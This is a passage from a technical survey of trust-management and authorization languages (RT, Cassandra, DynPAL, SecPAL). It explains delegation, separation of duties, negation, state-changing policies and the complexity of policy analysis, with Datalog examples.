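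RT^T adds manifold roles, whose members are sets of principals. If {Alice, Bob} is a member, Alice and Bob together have the role's privileges. The operator ⊙ builds such a role by joining a member of one role with a member of another, even if both are the same person. The operator ⊗ does the same but requires that the two members not overlap.

Li and colleagues use ⊗ for a small organization in which any employee may submit a purchase order and any manager may approve one, but nobody may do both for the same order:

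```
SOrg.place    <- SOrg.submit ⊗ SOrg.approve
SOrg.approve  <- SOrg.manager
SOrg.submit   <- SOrg.employee
SOrg.employee <- SOrg.manager
SOrg.manager  <- Alice
SOrg.manager  <- Bob
```

Alice and Bob each belong to both `SOrg.submit` and `SOrg.approve`, which allows four pairings. The operator excludes the two that pair a person with themselves, and the other two both produce {Alice, Bob}. If Alice submits an order, Bob can approve it but Alice can't.

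The first line translates to this rule:

```
m(sorg, place, Z) :- m(sorg, submit, Z1), m(sorg, approve, Z2), niset(Z, Z1, Z2).
```

The predicate `niset` is true if Z1 and Z2 have no member in common and Z is their union. The engine checks for common members by comparing two values it already has, not by finding that a credential is absent. New credentials can't make Alice and Bob the same principal, so the rule is monotonic.

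A policy can combine the two operators. Li and Mitchell describe a bank that requires a manager, two different cashiers and an auditor to approve a transaction. The manager may also serve as one of the cashiers, but the auditor must be someone else, so three people can be enough. The policy uses ⊗ for the two cashiers, ⊙ to add the manager, and ⊗ to add the auditor.

However, the operators compare principals, which are usually keys, while the policy is about people. A manager with two keys could submit an order with one and approve it with the other. In RTML, Li and colleagues address this with identity roles. The bank assigns each employee a unique number and certifies which number each key belongs to, and the policy requires the submitter's and approver's numbers to differ. This works only if the bank never assigns one person two numbers.

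### RT^D: acting for someone in one capacity

In earlier trust management systems, a requester implicitly used all of its rights in every request. An administrator doesn't need an administrator's rights just to read a file, and neither does a program that reads it for them. The problem grows when programs start other programs. For example, when a user's session starts a process that calls another process on a different host, each of them needs authority to act for the user.

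RT^D lets a principal delegate a role activation, which is the capacity to act as a member of a particular role. For example, Alice can sign a credential that lets process p1 act for "Alice as S.user", where `S.user` is the role of ordinary users on server S. Even if Alice is an administrator of S, p1 cannot use her administrator role. Among these early designs, RT^D comes closest to modeling an AI agent that acts for a user in only one capacity.

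The translation uses a new predicate, where `forRole(b, d, a.r)` means that B acts for D in D's capacity as a member of A.r. A member of a role acts for itself, so ordinary membership becomes `forRole(d, d, a.r)`. Alice's credential becomes a rule:

```
forRole(p1, alice, s.user) :- forRole(alice, alice, s.user).
```

Li and colleagues show how this works with an example from the access control calculus of Abadi and colleagues. Server S deletes file A only at the request of a known user on a trusted workstation, so its policy is `S.del(fileA) <- S.user ⊗ S.goodWS`. A certification authority vouches for the keys of Alice and of workstation ws1. When ws1 starts, it delegates its capacity as a good workstation to its operating system, os1, which later delegates it to p1, the process for Alice's login. Alice also delegates her capacity as a user to p1. Process p1 then delegates both capacities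 to ch, its secure channel to S, which carries the request.

```
1  forRole(ws1, ws1, s.goodWS)               ws1 is a good workstation
2  forRole(os1, ws1, s.goodWS)               from 1, delegation by ws1
3  forRole(p1, ws1, s.goodWS)                from 2, delegation by os1
4  forRole(alice, alice, s.user)             Alice is a user
5  forRole(p1, alice, s.user)                from 4, delegation by Alice
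6  forRole(ch, ws1, s.goodWS)                from 3, delegation by p1
7  forRole(ch, alice, s.user)                from 5, delegation by p1
8  forRole(req, ws1, s.goodWS)               from 6, the request
9  forRole(req, alice, s.user)               from 7, the request
10 forRole(req, {alice, ws1}, s.del(fileA))  from 8 and 9, by the policy
```

The system treats a request as another delegation from the channel to a dummy principal, `req`, that stands for the request. The second argument preserves the original source of the authority at each step, so S can record in its audit log that p1's request came from Alice on ws1.

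A delegate can use a role but gains no authority to define other roles. Suppose StateU lets a contractor's program act for it as an accredited university. If the program signs student credentials with its own key, EPub will not accept them, because the rule for linked roles requires the issuer itself to be a member of `EPub.university`. Without this restriction, anyone who acted for a university could also decide who its students were.

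RT^D's keyword `all`, however, delegates every capacity at once, which is convenient but removes the protection. RT also dropped Delegation Logic's limit on delegation depth, so p1 can pass Alice's capacity to any other process. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RT^D does not control delegation directly and suggest auditing instead. They expected these credentials to be short-lived and to travel with the request. RT^D was also untested. In 2002 they had a working engine only for RT0, and the first version of RTML did not include RT^D.

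### What evaluation costs

Li and colleagues proved that a service can compute every membership implied by a set of RT1 credentials in time O(MN^(v+2)), where M is the total size of the credentials and v is the largest number of variables in any one of them. N is an upper bound on the number of values a variable can take. If there are N₀ credentials and role names have at most p parameters, N is the larger of N₀ and pN₀.

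The 2 in the exponent comes from the translation into Datalog, which adds at most two variables, one for the member and, in a linked role, one for the intermediate principal. A rule with v + 2 variables, each taking on the order of N values, has on the order of N^(v+2) instances. Replacing all the rules with their instances gives a variable-free program of size O(MN^(v+2)), and evaluating it takes time proportional to its size.

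The bound therefore depends mostly on v. RT0 has no variables in its credentials, so its bound is MN². If N is 1,000, each additional variable multiplies the bound by 1,000. Binder's imported rules carried the same risk. In RT, the vocabulary fixes p. An inclusion can have at most p variables, and a linked role at most 2p. An intersection of k roles can have up to kp, but a service can reduce this to 2p by allowing only two roles per intersection.

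RT^T raises the exponent to v + 2t, where t is the largest number of principals that a member set can contain. In the bank's approval role, the manager, the two cashiers and the auditor could be four different people, so t = 4 and the exponent is v + 8. RT^D adds another factor of N. These are worst-case bounds, and an engine that starts from the request can often avoid most of the work.

The RT0 engine was a Java file of less than 40 kilobytes, while the general logic engine that Li had used for Delegation Logic took several megabytes. The researchers built a shared calendar and a file-sharing website on the RT0 engine. Calendar users chose their settings in dialog boxes, and the program translated those settings into RT. Both applications often needed policies that RT0 couldn't express, which led to several of RT's later features.

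### Datalog with constraints

Plain Datalog can't easily express permissions that cover a whole directory tree or a range of network ports. Listing every file is impossible if users can always create more. A rule that grants access to any port from 8000 to 8443 has a variable in its head that no predicate in the body restricts, so RT1 rejects it as unsafe.

Li and Mitchell (2003), in *Datalog with Constraints*, proposed allowing conditions such as "port = 80" or "host is under stanford.edu" in the body of a rule. A single fact can then represent infinitely many permissions. In their example, A lets B connect to port 80 on any host under stanford.edu from time t1 to t3, and lets B pass on any part of this permission. B then gives D access to cs.stanford.edu and everything under it, on any port, from t2 to t4. With `within` meaning the named domain or anything under it, the policy looks like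 this:

```
grant(a, b, H, P, T) :- H under stanford.edu, P = 80, T in [t1, t3].
grant(a, X, H, P, T) :- grant(b, X, H, P, T),
                        H under stanford.edu, P = 80, T in [t1, t3].
grant(b, d, H, P, T) :- H within cs.stanford.edu, T in [t2, t4].
```

To apply the second rule to B's grant, the engine combines the conditions on each variable. If the four times are in order, the result is:

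```
grant(a, d, H, P, T) :- H within cs.stanford.edu, P = 80, T in [t2, t3].
```

B tries to grant more than it has, but D receives only the overlap between the two grants. Attenuation means passing on a right with added restrictions, never fewer. Here it follows from evaluating the rules, so B doesn't have to write the narrower grant correctly.

Adding some kinds of condition can make evaluation intractable. Li and Mitchell call a class of constraints tractable if evaluation takes polynomial time in the size of the whole program when the size of each rule is bounded. Data complexity, which treats the rules as fixed, would be too weak a measure because each new delegation adds a rule.

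Conditions on trees, such as directories or domain names, are tractable because two subtrees either have nothing in common or one contains the other, so combining two conditions never produces a new one. Ranges can overlap and produce new ranges, but only a limited number, because *n* ranges have at most 2*n* endpoints. These endpoints divide the number line into at most 4*n* + 1 pieces, counting the endpoints themselves, and every overlap consists of some of these pieces.

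Conditions of the form "x is a subset of this set" are not tractable. Li and Mitchell construct a program with *n* stages, each with *n* rules that exclude different elements. Every way of choosing one rule from each stage produces a different fact, so *n*² rules produce *nⁿ* facts. When *n* is 10, a hundred rules produce ten billion facts.

Li and Mitchell therefore recommend conditions that each concern a single variable, apart from equality between two variables, and that belong to a class like trees or ranges. They argue that this covers most useful policies. Becker and Sewell (2004) left the choice open in their role-based language Cassandra, where a different class of constraints changes both what the language can express and how expensive it is to evaluate. (SecPAL later took another approach, checking a constraint only once its variables have values.)

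KeyNote allows much richer conditions, including multiplication of integers. Checking one request against them takes only ordinary arithmetic, but Li and Mitchell proved that no algorithm can compute the set of all requests that a collection of KeyNote credentials authorizes. Even for a single credential, no algorithm can always determine whether it authorizes any request at all. Li and Mitchell had never seen a realistic policy that needed this much expressive power, so it gave KeyNote users little benefit while making the language impossible to analyze fully.

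### What could become true later

RT's evaluation bound limits the time EPub needs to decide whether Alice gets a discount today. EPub needs a different method to work out who might get one next year, after ABU and the universities have issued new credentials. Li and colleagues call this security analysis in their 2005 paper. It starts from the current credentials and a list of restrictions, which specify the roles that cannot gain new defining credentials and those that cannot lose existing ones. All other roles can change in any way and any number of times.

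In their example, a company's system administrator, SA, controls a resource. Managers always have access and can share it, but only with employees. The human resources department, HR, keeps the lists of staff.

```
HR.manager         <- Alice
HR.programmer      <- Bob
HR.programmer      <- Carl
HR.employee        <- HR.programmer
HR.employee        <- HR.manager
SA.manager         <- HR.manager
SA.access          <- SA.manager
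SA.delegatedAccess <- SA.manager.access
Alice.access       <- Bob
SA.access          <- SA.delegatedAccess ∩ HR.employee
```

Alice and Bob currently have access, and Carl does not. Suppose the definitions of the three SA roles and `HR.employee` are fixed, and HR can add managers but not remove them. HR can still hire or dismiss programmers, and Alice can change who shares her access.

**Will Alice always have access?** Yes, because she still has access when the analyst deletes every credential that someone could remove and evaluates the rest. The credentials that connect her to `SA.access` through `HR.manager` remain, and adding others cannot take her access away because RT is monotonic. Bob has no such guarantee, since Alice can withdraw the credential that names him.

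Eve, an outsider, could get access if HR made her a manager. To check this, the analyst assumes that every role that can grow contains everyone, and evaluates the policy again. The same calculation shows that access need not stay limited to Alice and Bob.

**Will everyone with access always be an employee?** Yes, because people get access either as managers, whom HR always counts as employees, or through the last credential in the list, which requires them to be employees. This is a containment question, meaning a question about whether one role will always contain another.

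The analyst cannot answer containment questions by looking only at the smallest or the largest possible policy. One new credential might give access to an outsider, and another might make that outsider an employee. Both extremes could satisfy the requirement while some policy between them violates it. The difficulty depends on which credential forms the language allows:

| Question | Credential forms | Complexity |
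|---|---|---|
| Could a named person ever get access? | all four | polynomial |
| Will a named person always have access? | all four | polynomial |
| Will access always stay within a given list of people? | all four | polynomial |
| Could there be a time when nobody has access? | all four | polynomial |
| Will two roles never have a member in common? | all four | polynomial |
| Will one role always contain another? | member and inclusion | polynomial |
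| | with intersection | coNP-complete |
| | with linked roles | PSPACE-complete |
| | all four | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXP |

With intersections, containment is coNP-complete. It is as hard as checking that a propositional formula is true under every assignment, because an intersection acts as "and" and several credentials for the same role act as "or". No polynomial-time algorithm is known for such problems. Linked roles make containment PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Chains of role names behave like strings, and comparing two roles means comparing the sets of strings that two finite automata accept.

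For the full language, Li and colleagues showed that if containment can fail, there is a counterexample policy of at most exponential size. This puts the problem in coNEXP, but its exact complexity was still open in 2005.

A policy can therefore be quick to evaluate but hard to analyze. Evaluating a policy that uses all four forms takes time at most proportional to the cube of its size, because evaluation considers only the credentials that exist now. Checking containment means considering an unlimited number of sets of credentials that could exist later.

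The hard question is also the most useful one, because companies have requirements such as "only employees may have access." Li and colleagues call questions about named people unnatural, because a company would have to list everyone who should never have access, and it cannot know whom it will hire.

In an older model by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, which represents rights as a table of users and objects, administrators can write arbitrary commands for changing the table. This makes it undecidable whether a given user can ever obtain a particular right. Li and colleagues attribute RT's better result to its fixed patterns of change, since each step can only add or remove a credential of one of the four forms.

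They suggest that a security officer keep a list of such questions with the acceptable answers, and repeat the analysis before anyone changes a restricted role. This can enforce requirements that RT cannot express, such as a ban on holding two roles at once, but only if the owners of the restricted roles run the analysis and respect the result.

Later work made some hard cases practical to check. Reith, Niu and Winsborough (2007) translated containment questions into input for SMV, an existing model checker (a program that searches a system's possible states for a violation). Niu, Reith and Winsborough (2014) added ways to shrink a policy before the search and proved that doing so doesn't change the answer. In their tests, this often made automatic verification possible, and when a policy failed, their tools could show how the failure would happen.

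## Negation, revocation and changing state, 2002 to 2010

Binder and the original RT languages have no "not", yet many ordinary policies need one. For example, a patient forbids a particular doctor to read their record, or a company lets testers check code unless they wrote it. A bank rejects a certificate that its issuer has revoked, and pays an invoice only if nobody has paid it already. Some policies need a "not" even though they are stated without one. *Nonmonotonic Trust Management for P2P Applications*, by Czenko, Tran and colleagues, describes an online community in which a newcomer becomes a coordinator only if every existing coordinator agrees. A Datalog rule can't express "every" for a group without listing its members, so the policy has to check that no coordinator objects.

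### Two dangers

In the languages below, `not f` holds if the engine cannot derive f. Logicians call this negation as failure. It can leave a program without a clear meaning:

```
trusted(kim) :- not blocked(kim).
blocked(kim) :- not trusted(kim).
```

If Kim is trusted, the second rule derives nothing and the first rule holds. If Kim is blocked, the first rule derives nothing and the second holds. Each outcome satisfies both rules and neither outcome contains the other, so there is no least fixed point. Two services could therefore evaluate the same policy and reach opposite decisions. The single rule `trusted(kim) :- not trusted(kim)` is worse because it supports the fact only while the fact is absent. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) uses the same pattern, "p unless p", to show why researchers have proposed several rival meanings for such programs.

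The other danger arises even when the meaning is clear, and was one of DeTreville's reasons for leaving negation out of Binder: a requester can gain access by withholding a credential. Suppose a hospital learns about doctors only from the certificates they bring, and has this rule:

```
may_read(X) :- clinician(X), not struck_off(X).
```

The medical council has signed `clinician(lee)` and, later, `struck_off(lee)`. If Dr. Lee submits both certificates, the engine derives nothing and the hospital refuses access, but if Dr. Lee withholds the second, the engine derives `may_read(lee)`. A lost message or an unreachable server has the same effect, even when Dr. Lee is honest.

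Czenko and colleagues cite a principle from Dung and Thang that removes a client's incentive to withhold credentials. Decisions should be monotonic in the credentials the client submits but may be non-monotonic in what the service knows about the client. The hospital could therefore keep its rule if it fetched the list of struck-off doctors from the council. Binder's revocation options instead require recent evidence that a statement is still valid.

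### Stratified negation

Stratification prevents negation from making a program's meaning unclear. A program is stratified if its predicates can be numbered by layer so that the head of each rule is at least as high as every predicate in the body, and strictly higher than every predicate that the body negates. The two rules about Kim fail this test because each predicate would have to be higher than the other.

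The purchase-order policy can show how the layers work. As before, Ana manages Ben, Ben manages Chloe, Chloe manages Dev, and Dev has submitted r1. Ana has now submitted r2, and Ben is suspended. A request that nobody can approve goes to the board.

```
above(X, Y) :- manages(X, Y).
above(X, Z) :- manages(X, Y), above(Y, Z).
may_approve(X, R) :- submitted(Y, R), above(X, Y), not suspended(X).
covered(R)        :- may_approve(X, R).
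to_board(R)       :- submitted(Y, R), not covered(R).
```

| Layer | Predicates | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | manages, submitted, suspended, above | the six pairs in `above` |
| 1 | may_approve, covered | may_approve(chloe, r1), may_approve(ana, r1), covered(r1) |
| 2 | to_board | to_board(r2) |

The engine finishes each layer before it starts the next, so the list of covered requests is final when it evaluates `not covered(R)`. If it had started with the last rule, it would have sent r1 to the board as well. Within a layer, the negated facts are already settled, so evaluation works as in plain Datalog. The program therefore has a single meaning, and evaluation still takes polynomial time when the rules are fixed.

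The rules use the predicate `covered` to meet the safety condition, which requires every variable in a negated atom to get its value from a positive atom. If the last rule used `not may_approve(X, R)` instead, X would have no value.

Now suppose the company also suspends anyone whose request goes to the board:

```
suspended(X) :- submitted(X, R), to_board(R).
```

No numbering works now, because `suspended` must be lower than `may_approve` and also at least as high as `to_board`. The test is conservative because it depends only on the predicates, not on the data. With the facts above, every question still has a definite answer: r2 goes to the board, Ana is suspended, and only Chloe may approve r1.

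Stratification does nothing about withheld credentials. The hospital's rule about struck-off doctors is stratified.

### When nobody sees the whole policy

Someone has to see all the rules to number the layers. Between organizations nobody does, and two policies that are each stratified may form a circle when a service combines them. Czenko and colleagues therefore chose well-founded semantics, which accepts any program and makes each fact true, false or undefined. The engine repeatedly adds the facts it can derive. It also looks for groups of undecided facts that no rule could derive even if the whole group were false, and marks them false. Whatever remains when neither step changes anything is undefined. They illustrate this with six rules:

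```
p :- q.        q :- p.        r :- not q.
s :- not t.    t :- not s.    u :- not s.
```

The facts p and q have no support except each other, so both are false, which makes r true. The facts s and t each depend on the absence of the other, so they stay undefined, and so does u. In an access policy, undefined membership doesn't count as membership, so this kind of circular dependency leads to a refusal.

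Their extension of RT adds one credential form, with the operator ⊖ for exclusion:

```
Company.verifycode <- Company.tester ⊖ Company.developer
```

It translates to `m(company, verifycode, Z) :- m(company, tester, Z), not m(company, developer, Z)`. If Alice and Bob are testers and Alice also developed the code, only Bob may verify it. RT's manifold roles can express some such policies, but Czenko and colleagues found these roles cumbersome.

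The community of coordinators needs exclusion together with recursion. Each coordinator keeps a list of other coordinators it knows, a list of candidates it accepts, and a blacklist. Coordinator A combines them like this:

```
A.allCoord      <- A
A.allCoord      <- A.allCoord.coord
A.allCandidates <- A.allCoord.agreeToAdd
A.addCoord      <- A.allCandidates ⊖ A.objectionToAdd
```

The first two lines let A find every coordinator by following the links between them. The role `objectionToAdd` collects everyone's blacklists, so a single objection keeps a candidate out.

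The result is correct only if A has every blacklist. If a coordinator named Carol is offline, her missing blacklist looks the same as an empty one, and a candidate whom only she had rejected gets in. The method therefore assumes that each principal can produce all the credentials that define its own roles, and that A can reach everyone concerned. Czenko and colleagues consider this realistic for coordinators, who are central to the community, but not in general. Where the assumption fails, they suggest asking Carol to state explicitly that the candidate is not on her list, rather than inferring this from missing evidence. Carol still has to be available to answer. Their prototype stored all credentials in one place, so it did not test what happens when some are unavailable.

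### Cassandra and the health records

Cassandra, which Becker and Sewell published in 2004, has no "not" operator. A policy can still express negation by having one rule count the facts that match a condition and another require the count to be zero. A service may count only facts in its own policy, because a remote service might disclose some of its facts and withhold others.

Many of these local facts record which roles people are currently using. In Cassandra, being entitled to a role and having activated it are separate matters. Becker (2005), in *A formal security policy for an NHS electronic health record service*, gives an example with these two rules:

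```
canActivate(E, admin)   :- hasActivated(E, user), E in {alice, bob}.
isDeactivated(E, admin) :- isDeactivated(E, user).
```

Alice has activated her user role and asks for the administrator role. The engine checks that she hasn't already activated it, derives `canActivate(alice, admin)`, and adds the fact `hasActivated(alice, admin)` to the policy. When she later leaves the user role, the second rule ends her administrator role too, and the engine deletes both facts. These cascades happen only within one service. Becker and Sewell thought that revoking roles reliably across a network would be too hard, partly because each service would have to remember which others to notify.

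The conditions in a rule come from a constraint domain that all the services agree on. The simplest domain, which contains only equality, gives ordinary Datalog. The health-record policy needed integers, sets, and functions such as the current time. Some constraints that look harmless make evaluation undecidable. Becker and Sewell therefore proved that evaluation terminates in domains where finitely many answers cover any infinite collection of answers that uses the same few variables and constants. For the richer domain, they also required checking before evaluation that variables in sets and function calls will have definite values when the engine uses them.

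Becker and Sewell tested the design on a proposed national health-record system for England, working from a 570-page specification and other official documents. Their policy had 310 rules, 58 roles and 10 actions:

| What the rules decide | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| who may activate a role | 84 |
| who may deactivate a role | 84 |
| which roles end automatically when another ends | 52 |
| counts and other aggregates | 38 |
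| who may perform an action | 28 |
| who may request a credential | 24 |

Only 28 of the policy's rules directly permit an action, while 136 deal with removing roles. A trust management language without state would have left most of this policy to application code.

The policy also needed negation in several places. A patient can hide parts of a record, such as items about a liver problem, from everyone except their family doctor. A clinician treating the patient can override this in an emergency, but the system flags the access for the hospital's privacy officer to investigate. A clinician's certification ends when their hospital loses its registration, unless the hospital has another registration for the same period. Delegation and appointment appeared in so many variants that a fixed operator for each would not have been enough. Separation of duties, a standard example in the research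 literature, did not come up.

The exercise showed that the language could express a large policy, but it provided much less evidence about how well the system would run. With up to 10,000 patients, the prototype answered even the most complex requests in a fraction of a second, but the real system was expected to hold up to 100 million records. The prototype also simulated the network and did not yet support deactivating roles or requesting credentials, which together account for 160 of the policy's 310 rules.

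By the time of Becker's dissertation, *Cassandra* (2005), the policy had grown to 375 rules. Becker reports that the tests revealed a further problem. People want to know why the system refused them, but when a refusal depends on a negated condition, explaining it can expose what someone else wanted to hide. In Becker's example, a parent learns that access failed because their daughter had blocked them from all her records about abortion.

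### Decisions that change the facts

Cassandra's engine changes the stored facts when someone activates or deactivates a role, but a policy author cannot define other changes. Suppose a company requires one manager to initiate a payment and a different manager to authorize it. A rule can check that nobody has initiated the payment yet, but once the request is granted, the system has to record the initiation. In most languages, the reference monitor's code did this, so anyone who analyzed the rules alone would miss part of the policy.

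Becker and Nanz (2007), in *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies*, put these updates into the rules. Their language, SMP, extends Datalog with effects that add or remove a stored fact when the service grants a request. Its successor, DynPAL, comes from Becker (2009), in *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies*. In simplified notation, where `+` adds facts, `-` removes them and `_` stands for anyone, DynPAL's payment rules are:

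```
init(X, P)   :- manager(X), not initiated(_, P), +initiated(X, P).
cancel(X, P) :- manager(X), initiated(_, P), not authorized(_, P),
                -initiated(_, P).
auth(X, P)   :- manager(X), initiated(_, P), not initiated(X, P),
                not authorized(_, P), +authorized(X, P).
```

Suppose Alice and Bob are managers, and Alice has initiated payment p1:

| Request | Decision | Facts about p1 afterwards |
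|---|---|---|
| auth(alice, p1) | refused | initiated(alice, p1) |
| cancel(alice, p1) | granted | none |
| init(bob, p1) | granted | initiated(bob, p1) |
| auth(alice, p1) | granted | initiated(bob, p1), authorized(alice, p1) |

The same request fails at first and succeeds three steps later. After that, nobody can authorize p1 again, so the approval works only once.

Here no one can satisfy the "not" by withholding facts, because the service itself wrote the facts it checks. This protection depends on a single record, because two copies of the service with separate records could each authorize the same payment once.

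DynPAL executes the effects of a request as a transaction, so a failure partway through leaves the stored facts unchanged. A rule can also test a condition after its updates and cancel the whole transaction if the test fails, for instance if some manager is no longer a registered user. A safety condition rejects rules whose effects would be infinite or would depend on which proof the engine finds. SMP is more limited because it allows "not" only on stored facts and cannot record a refusal, which a policy would need to do to lock an account after several failed attempts.

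### What changing state costs

Deciding one request still takes little computation, because the engine evaluates a stratified program on the current facts and applies the updates. Predicting what a series of requests could lead to is much harder.

Becker and Nanz give an example based on a simplified health-record policy with separation of duties, under which nobody may be active as an administrator and a clinician at the same time. Charlie, an administrator, registers himself as a clinician and Bob as a patient. Charlie then leaves the administrator role, activates the clinician role, requests Bob's consent and, after Bob gives it, reads Bob's record. The policy permits each of the nine commands in the sequence. Bob has to cooperate in two of them, so the sequence doesn't let Charlie read the record without consent. The example shows that a ban on being active in two roles at once doesn't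 stop someone from using them in turn.

For SMP, Becker and Nanz proved that an algorithm can find the shortest sequences leading to a given state, but only if the policy has no variables. Becker's results for DynPAL show how the difficulty depends on the policy. They cover policies whose rules the analyst can expand into finite conditions on stored facts:

| Policy | Can any sequence of requests reach a given state? |
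|---|---|
| unlimited number of people and objects | semi-decidable |
| finite number | EXPSPACE-complete |
| finite number, fixed policy, conditions joined only by "and" | at most polynomial memory |
| the same, without "not" or removals | polynomial time |

Semi-decidable means that a search will find a sequence if one exists, but may run forever otherwise. EXPSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

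The last row shows how much easier monotonicity makes the analysis. If facts only accumulate and no condition requires a fact to be absent, granting one request never rules out another, so the analyst can carry out every possible request until no new facts appear. If conditions can use "not" or requests can remove facts, the order of requests matters, and *n* stored facts can form up to 2ⁿ states.

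Becker offers two practical methods. The first works for a finite group of people and objects. A program translates the policy into a planning problem, and existing AI planning software searches for a sequence of requests that reaches the goal. If it finds none, the goal is unreachable for that group and starting state, but may be reachable for others. The second method uses a theorem prover to show that, however many people take part, no request can ever break a given property, such as the rule that authors never review their own conference papers.

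Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies*, had kept the analysis decidable in a different way. They left the updates out of the policy and described them separately as a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with transitions between them. This can also represent changes that no user requested, but the policy author again has to maintain the rules and their effects in two places. (SecPAL, which Becker helped design in the same years, allows "not" only in queries.)

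## SecPAL: controlled delegation in near-English, 2006 to 2010

Binder and RT let a trusted party pass on its authority without limit. Delegation Logic does set limits, but a delegate can evade them by renaming a predicate. SecPAL, a language from Microsoft, sets limits that a delegate cannot evade this way. Blair Dillaway and Brian LaMacchia wrote the original design, and Becker, Fournet and Gordon defined it formally in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language* (2007). They suspected that organizations avoided policy languages because the languages were hard to use, so SecPAL statements read almost like English.

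### Assertions and three rules

A SecPAL statement, or assertion, has this form:

```
A says fact if fact1, ..., factn, c
```

A is the issuer. A fact consists of a subject and a verb phrase, such as `Alice can read /project`, and policy authors choose most of the verb phrases themselves. The last part, c, is a constraint, such as a time limit or a comparison between two file paths. The engine computes whether a constraint holds, but it must derive facts from assertions.

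In a SecPAL assertion issued by A, the facts after `if` are always statements by A. Suppose a computing cluster issues `Cluster says p can execute dbgrep if p is a researcher`, where p is a variable. This lets Alice execute dbgrep only if the engine can derive that Cluster says Alice is a researcher. To rely on someone else's statement, the cluster needs a separate assertion with the built-in verb phrase `can say`, whereas in Binder it could refer to that statement in the condition itself. If A says that B can say F, then A accepts F whenever B says it, much as with "controls" in the calculus of Abadi and colleagues. A second built-in phrase, `can act as`, gives one principal all the rights and attributes of another.

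Each `can say` has a flag. With `can say0`, B has to vouch for F without relying on anyone else. With `can say∞`, B may delegate the decision further.

Three deduction rules determine what follows from a set of assertions. In the table, F is a fact, and D, the flag in brackets, is 0 or ∞. The engine replaces all variables with constants when it applies a rule.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
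| cond | A has issued `A says F if F1, ..., Fn, c`; [D] A says each of F1 to Fn; c is true | [D] A says F |
| can say | [∞] A says B can say F, with flag D on `can say`; [D] B says F | [∞] A says F |
| can act as | [D] A says B can act as C; [D] A says C *verb phrase* | [D] A says B *verb phrase* |

To grant a request, a service must derive the matching fact with flag ∞. The can say rule never produces a conclusion with flag 0, so a fact with flag 0 is derived without any delegation, and all of SecPAL's limits on delegation follow from this.

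### The cluster and the file server

In the main example of Becker and colleagues, Alice wants to run a data-mining command on a computing cluster, but her data is on a file server. The cluster may have no record of Alice, and it may have no relationship with the file server. It accepts her command because STS, a security token server that it trusts, has signed that she is a researcher. The cluster then asks the file server for the data and forwards Alice's credentials. Three assertions matter for the server's decision:

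```
1  FileServer says Alice can read /project
2  FileServer says p can say∞ q can read f
       if p can read d, f ≼ d, confidential(f) ≠ yes
3  Alice says Cluster can read /project/data if time ≤ 7 September 2006
```

Alice supplied the first and third, and the second is the server's own policy. The constraint `f ≼ d` means that f is the same as d or lies somewhere under it. Anyone who can read a directory may therefore let others read the files in it, unless a file is confidential. The server derives its decision in four steps:

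```
4  [∞] FileServer says Alice can read /project
         from 1, by cond
5  [∞] FileServer says Alice can say∞ Cluster can read /project/data
         from 2 and 4, by cond
6  [∞] Alice says Cluster can read /project/data
         from 3, by cond
7  [∞] FileServer says Cluster can read /project/data
         from 5 and 6, by can say
```

In step 5, p is Alice, q is Cluster, f is `/project/data` and d is `/project`. The server checks in this step that the file is under the directory and is not confidential. In step 6, it checks Alice's time limit. If Alice had named a file outside `/project`, step 5 would have failed.

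The cluster may split the job among several machines, so that one of them, Node23, needs the data too. The cluster can sign an assertion that Node23 can read `/project/data`, and the server then applies assertion 2 again with Cluster as p. Alternatively, the server can issue `FileServer says Node23 can act as Cluster`. This is simpler but very broad, because it gives Node23 every right the server gives to Cluster, including any authority to delegate. Becker (2009) dropped `can act as` in a later technical report, *SecPAL*, because it had proved of little use in practice. The report replaced it with hierarchies, in which the policy author chooses which predicates and arguments inherit.

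### Limiting how far a right can travel

An issuer in Delegation Logic can set any whole number as the depth limit, while SPKI certificates allow either no further delegation or unlimited delegation. Li and colleagues quote two reasons SPKI's designers gave for leaving out numeric limits. First, nobody can predict the right depth, since a user may always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. Second, a depth limit does little to contain a permission if every holder can still pass it to any number of others. Li and colleagues answer that a limit of 2 handles the laptop case fairly well. Users could misuse the extra level to delegate to another person, but SPKI can allow the laptop key only by allowing unlimited delegation.

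SecPAL's two flags look like SPKI's choice. However, the fact after `can say` may itself contain `can say`, and nesting expresses any fixed depth. Here Alice lets Bob name her friends and pass this authority on once:

```
1  Alice says Bob can say0 p is a friend
2  Alice says Bob can say0 p can say0 q is a friend
3  Bob says Charlie can say0 p is a friend
4  Charlie says Eve is a friend
```

Assertion 1 covers the friends Bob names, and assertion 2 covers those named by someone Bob has chosen. Eve becomes Alice's friend as follows:

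```
5  [∞] Alice says Bob can say0 Charlie can say0 Eve is a friend   from 2
6  [0] Bob says Charlie can say0 Eve is a friend                  from 3
7  [∞] Alice says Charlie can say0 Eve is a friend                from 5 and 6
8  [0] Charlie says Eve is a friend                               from 4
9  [∞] Alice says Eve is a friend                                 from 7 and 8
```

Suppose Charlie signs an assertion that Doris can say who is a friend, and Doris names Frank. Alice's engine needs "Charlie says Frank is a friend" with flag 0. It can derive this only through the can say rule, which gives flag ∞, so the chain stops at Charlie. To allow one more step, Alice adds an assertion with three nested `can say0` phrases.

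The flags have to match exactly. Becker and colleagues write Bob's assertion with `can say∞`, but assertion 2 has `can say0` in that position, so the three rules derive nothing for Alice.

### Evading the limit by renaming a predicate

In Delegation Logic, the same policy needs two statements. A depth of 2 allows one further delegation, and a depth of 1 allows none:

```
Alice delegates friend(X)^2 to Bob.
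Bob delegates friend(X)^1 to Charlie.
```

Charlie may name friends but may not let Doris name them. To get around this, Charlie invents a second predicate:

```
Charlie says friend(X) if Charlie says friend2(X).
Charlie delegates friend2(X)^1 to Doris.
Doris says friend2(frank).
```

Nobody has restricted `friend2`, so Charlie can delegate it. When the compiler translates these statements into ordinary rules, it gives each a length, which is 1 for a direct statement and grows by 1 with each delegation. A delegation of depth *d* accepts only statements of length *d* or less.

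| Statement | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Doris says friend2(frank) | 1 | Doris signed it |
| Charlie says friend2(frank) | 2 | Charlie's delegation to Doris |
| Charlie says friend(frank) | 1 | Charlie's rule |
| Bob says friend(frank) | 2 | Bob's delegation, which accepts length 1 |
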